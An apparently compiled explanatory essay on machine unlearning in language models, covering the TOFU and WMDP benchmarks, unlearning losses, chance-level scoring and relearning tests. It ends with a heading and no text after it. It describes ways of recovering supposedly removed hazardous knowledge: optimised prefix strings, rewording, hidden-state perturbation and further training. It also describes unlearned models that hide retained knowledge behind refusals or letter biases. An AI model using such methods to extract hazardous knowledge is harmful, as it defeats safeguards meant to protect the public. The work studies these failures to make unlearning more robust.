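# What machine unlearning experiments can show about mechanisms inside neural networks

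## Unlearning experiments and the claims drawn from them

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it stops showing chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Privacy law motivated most of the early work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a request may arrive after a company has already trained a model on the data. With large language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of web pages and books, people now also want to remove copyrighted novels, toxic language and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

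Retraining a large model for every such request costs too much, so researchers adjust the existing model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and then test it. When the adjusted model fails questions it used to answer, the failure is much less direct evidence than it seems for mechanistic claims, meaning claims about how a network stores, retrieves or uses knowledge. Examples are that the knowledge has left the weights, that it was in the components the researchers edited, or that it had a certain form there.

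### One experiment from start to finish

The cleanest example is *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark, or shared test for comparing methods, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from these 4,000 pairs. Without detailed instructions, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes" and "whispers", so the team fixed birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and title words in advance.

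The experiment starts with a language model that was not trained on any text about the authors, such as Meta's Llama-2-7B, and trains it on all 4,000 pairs to produce the original model. This raises ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much the model's answers overlap with the reference answers, from 0.36 to 0.98 out of 1. The researchers then split the data into a forget set, the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors that the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which contains the pairs about all the others. The unlearning update is a short further round of training that makes the forget-set answers less likely, usually while holding performance on the retain set. Finally, the researchers test the result on both sets, on questions about real authors and on general facts about the world, because damage tends to spread from the forget set to related knowledge.

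Successful unlearning should lower a model's score on the forget set to that of a model that never learned the material, which is usually above zero. To provide this comparison, Maini and colleagues train a second model, from the same starting point, on the retain set alone. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) report an overlap of about 0.39 on the forget questions for such a model, against 0.96 for the original. Much of that 0.39 is presumably due to answers repeating the author's name and the wording of the question. An unlearned model that scored zero would differ from one that never learned the material, and the difference could reveal what someone had tried to remove.

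TOFU turns the comparison into a number. For each forget question, the truth ratio divides the average probability that the model gives to five false answers by the probability that it gives to a paraphrase of the true one:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\hat a$ runs over the false answers, $\tilde a$ is the paraphrase, and the exponents correct for length. The unlearned model and the retain-only model each yield a distribution of these ratios. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two distributions by their largest gap, and TOFU calls the resulting p-value forget quality. A high p-value means that the test detected no difference between the models' ratios, which is weaker than showing that there is none. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried exceeded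 0.05 on the two-author task. Some did on larger forget sets, but those models had become useless, and one answer ended by repeating the word "running".

### Three families of method

Most updates minimise a forget loss, computed on the forget set, plus a constant times a retain loss, computed on the retain set. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

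Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising, rather than lowering, the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on the forget set. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. With a retain loss added, the method is called gradient difference, and it remains one of the most widely adopted methods, according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026). Its weakness is that the probability can keep shrinking towards zero, so the loss can rise without limit and the update has no stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which forget quality improves briefly before both it and the model's general usefulness drop and the text turns to gibberish.

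Their own method, NPO, borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answers, and the forget set supplies them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely, so the updates fade for material the model has already stopped producing. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues object that the starting weight of 1 makes NPO behave like gradient ascent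 just when the model is easiest to damage, and that the comparison with the original model directs unlearning toward answers that were weak to begin with. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer. On the ten-author task it reached a forget quality of 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO, with nearly the same usefulness. But without the reference, SimNPO often drifts far from the original model and loses usefulness even with a retain loss, according to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025).

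Representation misdirection, or RMU, leaves the answers alone and works on hidden states, the vectors that a network holds at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that also introduced WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

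In the first term, $x_f$ is a text from the forget set with $L_f$ tokens, and $M_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at one chosen layer $\ell$ of the model being updated. The unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ has a random direction that is drawn once and then fixed, and the constant $c$ scales it. The term therefore pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards a single meaningless point. The second term runs over texts $x_r$ from the retain set, with $L_r$ tokens each, and keeps their hidden states close to $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$, the hidden states of the frozen original model. The constant $\alpha$ scales the second term. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant, Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the size of the original hidden states. The update changes weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, so the other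 weights still encode whatever they encoded before.

These losses reward a low probability or a scrambled vector. They contain no term for what the weights encode, so any change to the network that produces the rewarded result will lower the loss.

### Hidden states, attention and value vectors

Understanding what those changes might be requires a rough picture of the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. Each token enters as a vector, and every layer adds the output of attention and then the output of a feed-forward layer, also called the MLP. The running total is the hidden state. Attention adds information from other positions. For example, in the text "Mirela Dostan was born in", attention can carry something about the name forward to the last word, where the model must predict a city. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information by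 different rules. The MLP works on each position separately. The model computes a score for every possible next token from the final hidden state at a position.

Ignoring small constant terms, one can write the feed-forward layer as a sum:

$$\text{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = f(W_K \mathbf{x})\,W_V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}} m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

The input $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state. The layer takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with each row $\mathbf{k}_i$ of the first matrix, called a key, and applies the function $f$ to get a coefficient $m_i$. Each row $\mathbf{v}_i$ of the second matrix is a value vector. The layer multiplies each value vector by its coefficient and adds up the results. The number of value vectors, $d_{\text{ff}}$, is typically four times the dimension of the hidden state.

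*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) added to this algebra the conjecture that each key responds to some pattern in the text and its value vector favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Many later researchers treat value vectors as the place where a model stores facts, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues adopt this idea as a working assumption in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more cautiously calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the layer. A fact could just as well be spread over hundreds of value vectors, or stored partly in attention.

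### One wrong answer, several networks

Suppose that a model has learned that the invented novelist Mirela Dostan was born in Bergen, and that a single value vector carries this fact, which is unrealistic. The vector adds 2 points to the score for "Bergen" per unit of its coefficient, and the novelist's name sets the coefficient to 3, so "Bergen" gets 6 points. "Lisbon", which the model would predict from the sound of the name, gets 4, so the model answers "Bergen". After unlearning, it answers "Lisbon". The table shows three ways this could happen, alongside the original model and the retain-only model.

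| Network | Coefficient × push towards "Bergen" | Added by later layers | "Bergen" total | "Lisbon" total | Do the weights still hold the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 × 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| A: the name no longer triggers the value vector | 0 × 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| B: a later layer cancels the contribution | 3 × 2 | −6 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| C: the value vector has lost its content | 3 × 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |
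| Retain-only | no such value vector | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |

The last four networks give the same answer to this question with the same scores, so a statistical comparison of their outputs, including forget quality, could not distinguish them, but other tests could. In network B, "Bergen" can still be read from the hidden states between the value vector and the layer that cancels it. In network A it cannot, at least for this prompt, although a different phrasing might activate the coefficient again.

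Behaviour and mechanism are only loosely related in real models too. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on four language models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change the network in quite different ways.

So it matters which claim a researcher is making. Roughly in order of how much evidence they need, the candidates are these:

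1. The model does not output the answer. This covers only the prompts and the scoring that the researchers used.
2. Suppression: the weights still encode the knowledge, but it no longer reaches the output. Networks A and B fit.
3. The hidden states do not contain the knowledge. Researchers test this with probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from hidden states, or by copying hidden states from one run into another (activation patching).
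4. Removal: the weights no longer encode the knowledge, judged against a retain-only model. Only network C fits.
5. Component C stored the knowledge, where the component may be a layer, an attention head or a set of value vectors.
6. The knowledge had form F, for instance a single direction in the space of hidden states, or a separate entry for each fact.

Meeting a later claim on the list does not always mean meeting the earlier ones, since suppression and removal exclude each other. Network A satisfies the third claim but not the fourth, so failing to find the knowledge in the hidden states does not establish that it was removed. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post on a 2024 paper by Deeb and Roger, makes this point against earlier work that relied on failed probes and on resistance to trick prompts. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial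 Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also argue that the weights can keep knowledge that the outputs show no sign of, and that success should therefore be defined by the network's internals or by what an attacker could extract.

Claims five and six also differ from the first four in that they describe the original model, not the model after unlearning. Papers often conflate the two models. In network B, an analyst looking for the weights that the update changed would find the later layer that subtracts 6 points. That layer explains how the update stops the answer, but it never stored the fact, and undoing the change would bring back "Bergen". The reverse mistake is also possible, because causal tracing, which finds the hidden states an answer depends on, may pick out a layer of the original model that the unlearning update does not change. Lee and colleagues make this distinction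 when they cite earlier work by Hong and colleagues, in which current methods altered how knowledge is retrieved and not the value vectors that supposedly hold it. On that reading, unlearning mostly shows how forgetting works.

### Removing data and removing a concept

So far, "the knowledge" has meant both the examples in a forget set and the thing they are examples of, which is often what a researcher wants to remove. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose separate words for these two goals in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, $\mathcal{S}$ for the forget set and $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure. Untraining aims at $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S})$, a model trained without those particular examples. Unlearning in their narrower sense aims at $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}^{\text{full}})$,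 where $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept or behaviour, whether or not it appears in the forget set.

The standard formal definition of unlearning turns out to define untraining. Training involves chance, so each side of the comparison is a distribution over possible weights. An unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ meets the definition if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

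$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U} \in R] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged, for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. This is a condition on weights, and a strict one. Nobody checks it directly for a large language model: the guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition, which only approximated the check through outputs, called for more than 500 copies of the model, as Maini and colleagues note.

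Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a classifier of shapes whose forget set holds two circles and one star. Many other circles remain in the training data, so a perfectly untrained model still classifies the two forgotten circles correctly. It gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. A model that had unlearned the concepts would fail on all circles and all stars. How much untraining changes the model depends on how much each example mattered, which can be measured by comparing models trained with and without it. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" matters a great deal, since no model would call it a chair without having seen the label. For a typical example the difference is close to zero, so untraining it correctly means leaving the model as it is.

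A correct answer to a forget-set question can therefore mean that untraining succeeded and unlearning failed in the same model. The retain-only model is a valid comparison for unlearning a concept only when the forget set contains every example of that concept. Ataee and Triantafillou place TOFU nearer to untraining and WMDP nearer to unlearning. In TOFU, the two goals arguably coincide for knowledge of one invented author, because everything the model could learn about that author is in 20 pairs, all of which go into the forget set together. In WMDP, information about hazardous biology is scattered through pretraining data that outside researchers usually cannot inspect, and the texts in the forget set may not even have been part of that data. Nobody can list $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$, so nobody can train a model without it. Researchers usually compare the unlearned model's score with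 chance level instead, which is 25% on questions with four options.

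## What chance-level benchmark accuracy shows

Researchers most often compare scores with chance level on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). Publishing the most dangerous material would itself help attackers, so the academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions asked about neighbouring material, such as the science that someone would need to learn first. WMDP therefore tests hazardous knowledge only indirectly. Its questions cover less hazardous material, and its scores measure how often a model picks the right option, which is not the same as whether it knows the answer.

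Some evidence suggests that accuracy on the public questions tracks more hazardous knowledge. Experts set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the open chat model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. But with only 122 questions, the margin of error is almost 8 percentage points. The private questions were also multiple choice, so the comparison does not test whether multiple-choice accuracy is a good measure of knowledge.

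### How much knowledge fits into a score of 25%

A model that guesses on $n$ questions gets 25% right on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}$. For the 1,273 biology questions this is 1.2 points, so about 95% of guessing models would score within 2.4 points of 25%. Now suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions, always gives them, and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

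$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3k}{4}$$

A measured score of 25% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 27.4%, which corresponds to $k = 0.032$. The model could therefore still answer about 3% of the questions, or 40 of them, without guessing. The table gives the same calculation for the other subjects, along with Zephyr-7B's scores.

| Subject | Questions | 95% range around 25% | Most that a model scoring 25% could know | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B after RMU |
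|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | ±2.4 points | 3.2% | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | ±1.9 points | 2.5% | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| Chemistry | 408 | ±4.2 points | 5.6% | 45.8% | 45.8% (not unlearned) |

*The WMDP Benchmark* describes the biology and cybersecurity scores after RMU as near random, but sampling error does not explain how far they are above the 25% expected from guessing. By the formula, a biology score of 31.2% means that the model still answers about 8% of the questions, or 105 of them, correctly without guessing. RMU lowered the biology score of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, from 74.8% to 34.0%, which corresponds to 12% of the questions answered without guessing.

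However, a model can beat 25% without knowing any biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. They therefore made a stricter set of 868 questions by dropping those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a set of 1,076 questions for which they hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer texts.

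The same team came close to building the retain-only model that WMDP lacks. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. The filter removed documents containing two or more terms from a hazardous-biology list, about 8% of the pretraining documents, though some relevant text presumably got through. The filtered models scored at chance when the options were hidden. On the stricter multiple-choice set, they scored slightly higher than models trained on the unfiltered data and then subjected to circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles hidden states on forget-set text. So a lower score does not necessarily mean that an unlearned model is more like one that never learned the material.

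### Knowing an answer without giving it

The 3% limit depends on the assumption that the model gives every answer it knows. Let $s$ be the probability that it picks the right option when it knows the answer. Then

$$a = ks + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

and setting $a = 1/4$ gives $k(s - 1/4) = 0$. Either the model knows nothing, or $s = 1/4$, in which case $k$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A model that knows all 1,273 answers will still score about 25% if something unrelated to the answers determines its choices. Adding questions does not help, because it shrinks the sampling error and leaves $s$ unknown.

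An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues comes close to showing this directly. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology papers and put the relevant abstract, which contained the answer, into the prompt. The models that were only filtered did well, but those that had also gone through circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong. Missing information therefore could not have caused their failure.

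A more mundane possibility is that the model does not answer in the required format. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions and on reworded versions of them. They counted an answer as correctly formatted only if the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D. A version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU managed this about 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were correct. Anything else, such as a refusal, an explanation or gibberish, received 25%, the expected score of a guess. The overall score was therefore about

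$$0.4 \times 0.40 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.31$$

and almost half of it comes from the scoring rule. If the researchers had marked the badly formatted answers as wrong, the same outputs would have scored 16%. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another unlearning method, also ended up at about 30%, but 90% of its answers were in the right format and most of them were wrong.

The usual alternative is to ignore the model's written answer and take whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the next token. The WMDP team scored its models this way, which gives an answer to every question even if the model would have written gibberish. Jang and colleagues found that the two kinds of score rose and fell together across methods. They concluded that bad formatting was not concealing the models' knowledge, although they also took the 40% accuracy on well-formatted answers as a hint that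 some knowledge remained. These findings are compatible, because if the RMU model gets about 31% by letter probabilities and 40% on the questions it answers properly, it must get about 25%, or chance, on the rest. It is therefore unlikely that the right letter was usually the most probable of the four when the model wrote something else. Knowledge could still remain deeper in the network without affecting the letter probabilities.

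Letter probabilities do not help when a model prefers one letter whatever it stands for. Such a model scores about 25% on four-option questions if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found such a preference after gradient ascent, NPO and related methods. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option, always in position E. The unlearned models chose it very often, but they chose E at a similarly high rate when it held an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, so the choice was not good evidence that they were admitting ignorance. With the positions shuffled, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Counting the chosen letters would reveal this preference, as would asking each question several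 times with the options in a different order.

Refusal mostly affects open questions. Gu and colleagues also tested a model whose unlearning consisted of training it to say "I don't know". It refused many open questions about hazardous biology but kept a high multiple-choice accuracy on the same material, so in this case the benchmark revealed knowledge that the refusals had hidden. They then gave an RMU model similar refusal training. It refused 63% of questions the first time it was asked, but only 26% both the first and second time. Since its multiple-choice accuracy was low, it presumably made up some of its second answers.

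A model that has lost most of its abilities will also score 25%, so a low score alone does not show that the forgetting was targeted. When the WMDP team tried older methods on Zephyr-7B, two of them cut its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.3 to 1.4 or less, yet left biology accuracy at 44% and 60%. RMU did far less general damage, but it was not precise. On MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, accuracy in virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, while college biology lost only 5 points. Jang and colleagues found that four of the methods that held up against rewording had also lowered scores on a short version of MMLU, so their robustness may be partly due to lost ability.

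An answer can also degrade and still contain the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU, a question about what language a fictional author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the reference answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the response's overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, but the response still contained the key word, "English".

The last route is rewording the questions. When Jang and colleagues did this, accuracy barely changed for most methods, including RMU. But one kind of rewording raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The rewording made the same change to all 1,273 questions, so it could not have given the model the answers, and always choosing the longest option would have scored below 57.3%. By the guessing formula, the ELM model answered about 43% of the questions from knowledge rather than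 by guessing, and the original model about 55%. So most of the knowledge was still in the ELM model. The standard score was about 30% for both ELM and RMU, so it had not distinguished them.

### Why a score below chance is suspicious

A model can do worse than guessing only by avoiding the right option, so the network must carry some information about which option is right. Suppose that an unlearned model scores 15% on the biology questions. That is eight standard errors below chance, and a model that had never learned the material would not score so low. Since $s$ cannot be negative, the formula gives $k \ge 1 - 4a$, so the network would have to carry information that identifies the right answer to at least 40% of the questions.

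Many unlearning methods directly penalise the correct answer, so a below-chance score can plausibly be a side effect of a method working as designed. Gu and colleagues report that gradient ascent and related methods sharply lower the probability of the correct answer and concentrate the remaining probability on a few rare or irrelevant tokens.

A score below chance may not show that a model has kept its knowledge of biology. The RMU model's 16% is below chance only because the model often gave no letter, and badly formatted answers were marked wrong. A model could also score below chance using information unrelated to biology. The longest option is correct on 46% of the questions, so a model that knew only which option was longest could avoid it, guess among the other three, and score 18% (54% divided by three). A score below chance is convincing evidence of knowledge only if the model gave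 a valid choice on every question and still scores below chance on questions without such cues, like the stricter set of 868.

### Feng and colleagues on inconclusive tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that standard tests can make unlearning look either more or less successful than it was. One reason is that results depend on the form of the task. Let $p$ be the full prompt with its options and $q$ the question alone. A researcher can choose either the most probable letter or the most probable answer text, corrected for length:

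$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p), \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q)$$

Unlearning can appear to have failed when a model is scored by letter probability, yet appear to have held when the same model is scored on the answers it writes out. Feng and colleagues used an attack by Łucki and colleagues that searches for a string of 100 tokens that brings back forgotten answers when placed before a question. With the string in place, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the WMDP biology questions right by letter probability, but only 26.3% when the team checked its written answers. Part of this gap may come from the questions themselves, since O'Brien and colleagues had to exclude some that make no sense without the answer options.

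Even the ranking of unlearning methods can change with the definition of a correct answer. For 100 questions from each WMDP subject, the team searched for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly, and counted a success if the text was short enough. When the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, RMU and NPO both looked slightly better than no unlearning. When it had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both looked much better. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above that of the original model.

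Feng and colleagues also object that a test may supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can carry roughly $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. They estimate that encoding enough answers to reach 55% on 1,300 questions takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the string could in principle contain them. To see whether such strings can help a model that has not undergone unlearning, they trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a string on this copy using seven questions. Putting the string before the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not had this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

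The capacity argument is weaker than it looks. Łucki and colleagues optimised their string on fewer than ten questions, so it cannot have picked up the answers to the other 1,260 or so from them, but it could have picked up a rule for taking the test. "Choose the longest option" fits easily into 100 tokens and scores 46% without any knowledge of biology. The Llama result does not separate the possibilities either, since the string may have helped a weak model use knowledge it already had.

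Two other results make the test-taking explanation more plausible. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by perturbing hidden states, and accuracy rose on multiple-choice questions but not when the models weren't shown the options. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple choice. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known anything about.

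They recommend that researchers report results in several formats, and that they measure and limit how much information a test can give the model. They also suggest testing for memorised text as an extra check, which is strong evidence that unlearning failed if the text is found but inconclusive otherwise. The advice on formats is the most useful for chance-level scores, because a model that scores 25% by letter, by answer text and in free writing has passed three tests with different weaknesses.

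### Questions that the forget set never covered

Another problem is that the benchmark questions may test knowledge that the forget set doesn't contain. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched the texts that researchers use as the forget set for the longer words in each correct WMDP answer. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

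Many of these matches are accidental. The team read the first five cybersecurity matches and found only one in which the text would help answer the question. In another, the question was about a program's return address, but the text mentioned a network card's hardware address. From this sample they estimate that the forget set covers 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. That is little more than a guess, because the 95% interval for one success in five runs from about 1% to 72%, which would put the covered share anywhere between almost nothing and a third. The word search can also miss real overlap, because a text may teach the same thing in other words. The forget set probably covers the biology questions much better, since it includes the papers that the WMDP team used to write them.

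If the estimate is roughly right, a score that hardly moves does not necessarily mean that unlearning failed. Zephyr-7B's score of 44.0% on cybersecurity corresponds to having learned about a quarter of the answers. If it had also learned a quarter of the answers that the forget set covers, removing exactly those would lower its score by only 2 or 3 points. Hu and colleagues' method, also called SHRED, lowered the score by about 3 to 5 points. That could be close to complete success for untraining, which aims to undo the effect of particular texts, but someone expecting the score to fall to 25% would call it a failure.

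RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 16 points. At a coverage of 15%, losing every covered answer would have lowered it by at most 11, even if the model had known them all. So RMU probably affected answers that the forget set did not teach. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a disruption of reasoning about the whole domain. The WMDP team may have wanted this effect, since they were looking for methods that generalise from a limited sample to an entire area of hazardous knowledge. The score doesn't show whether RMU removed knowledge of that area or made the model bad at questions about it. Either way, we cannot infer from the fall that the model had learned the lost answers from texts like those in the forget set.

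### When the score is enough

A chance score establishes the first claim listed in the previous section, that the model does no better than guessing on these questions, with this wording and this way of scoring. Sometimes that is what a researcher needs to know. The WMDP team had in mind a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers see only outputs and token probabilities. For that company, a low score that holds up under different wordings, formats and attacks is good evidence that customers will not easily get the answers, whatever happens inside the network.

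The score is more informative when it is high. If a model still scores well above what a comparable model without the knowledge would score, the knowledge has not been removed, and this conclusion requires no theory about mechanisms. The benchmark is therefore an easy way to reject methods. A chance score can also support a claim of ignorance when there is independent reason to expect ignorance, as with the filtered models, which had read little of the relevant text.

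Chance-level accuracy does not show that the knowledge has been removed. *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced RMU, says that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. This also matters in practice for a model whose weights anyone can download, since a short round of further training can bring much of the accuracy back.

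## What recovery through further training shows

In a relearning test, researchers train an unlearned model further and measure how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. If it returns quickly, they often conclude that it never left the weights. They are assuming that the new training data did not contain the answers, which the model could otherwise have learned again, and that a model without the knowledge would have improved more slowly on the same data. Performance may also recover for other reasons, such as the training repairing damage that unlearning did to the model's general ability to answer questions. Few experiments rule out all of these possibilities.

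### Training on the forget set itself

The simplest test is to train the unlearned model on the forget set and then question it about the same material. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, does this with one pass over the forget set of TOFU. A model that had never read about TOFU's invented authors would improve too, since the training text contains the answers. Only a difference in how quickly the two models improve could be informative, and measuring it requires a comparison model trained only on the retain set.

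*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a retain-only model in its comparison. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the answers rapidly, the model unlearned with the paper's own method recovered them more slowly, and the retain-only model learned them most slowly. The models that recovered rapidly therefore probably kept some of the information. But the paper measures each model's gain from its own starting point, and gradient ascent can push a model far below the score of a retain-only model. Part of the gain may therefore be a return to the level of a model that never learned the answers, for example from gibberish to a fluent wrong answer that shares words with the right one.

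*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adjusts for the starting point by computing

$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_0}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the forget-set answers at check $t$ during the training, $p_0$ is their probability just after unlearning, and $p_{\text{FT}}$ is their probability in the original model. A value of 0 means none of the lost probability returned, and 1 means all of it did. The training covers 40 of the 400 forget questions and the test covers all 400, so relearning those 40 alone would give about 0.1. SimNPO models averaged between 0.31 and 0.35 during the training, so answers to some of the other 360 questions must have become more likely too. Some of this increase could still be guesswork, because the answer to one question about an author can give hints about another.

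### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They chose facts for which knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on a random four fifths of the facts ($T$) and tested it on the remaining fifth ($V$). The retraining data does not contain the answers in $V$, but if unlearning blocked all the facts in the same way, unblocking $T$ may unblock $V$ too.

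Information theory makes the reasoning exact. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question in $V$, $\theta$ the original weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $R_T$ retraining on $T$. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but the year could have been 1949, so $Y$ counts as random. Deeb and Roger call the answer removed if $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, which means that the unlearned weights carry no trace of which answer was true. If $T$ reveals nothing about $Y$, then

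$$I(R_T(U(\theta));\, Y) \le I(U(\theta);\, Y \mid T)$$

Whatever the retrained model knows about $Y$ must come from the unlearned weights, because the retraining supplied no information about it. If accuracy on $V$ is higher than guessing and test-taking tricks can explain, those weights still held some of the answers, however long the retraining took.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four datasets. Years contains questions about when twentieth-century events happened. The second dataset consists of MMLU exam questions regrouped into categories that share little information. WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, leaving out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The model had learned the facts in these three datasets during pretraining. For the fourth, Random Birthdays, the team invented names and birth years and trained the model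 on them before unlearning. Each fifth of a dataset held 157 facts. The team used plain sentences for unlearning but four-option questions for retraining and testing, so a method could not succeed just by breaking one format.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained knowledge. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

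For the facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU reduced accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on Years.

### Correcting the recovery rate for chance

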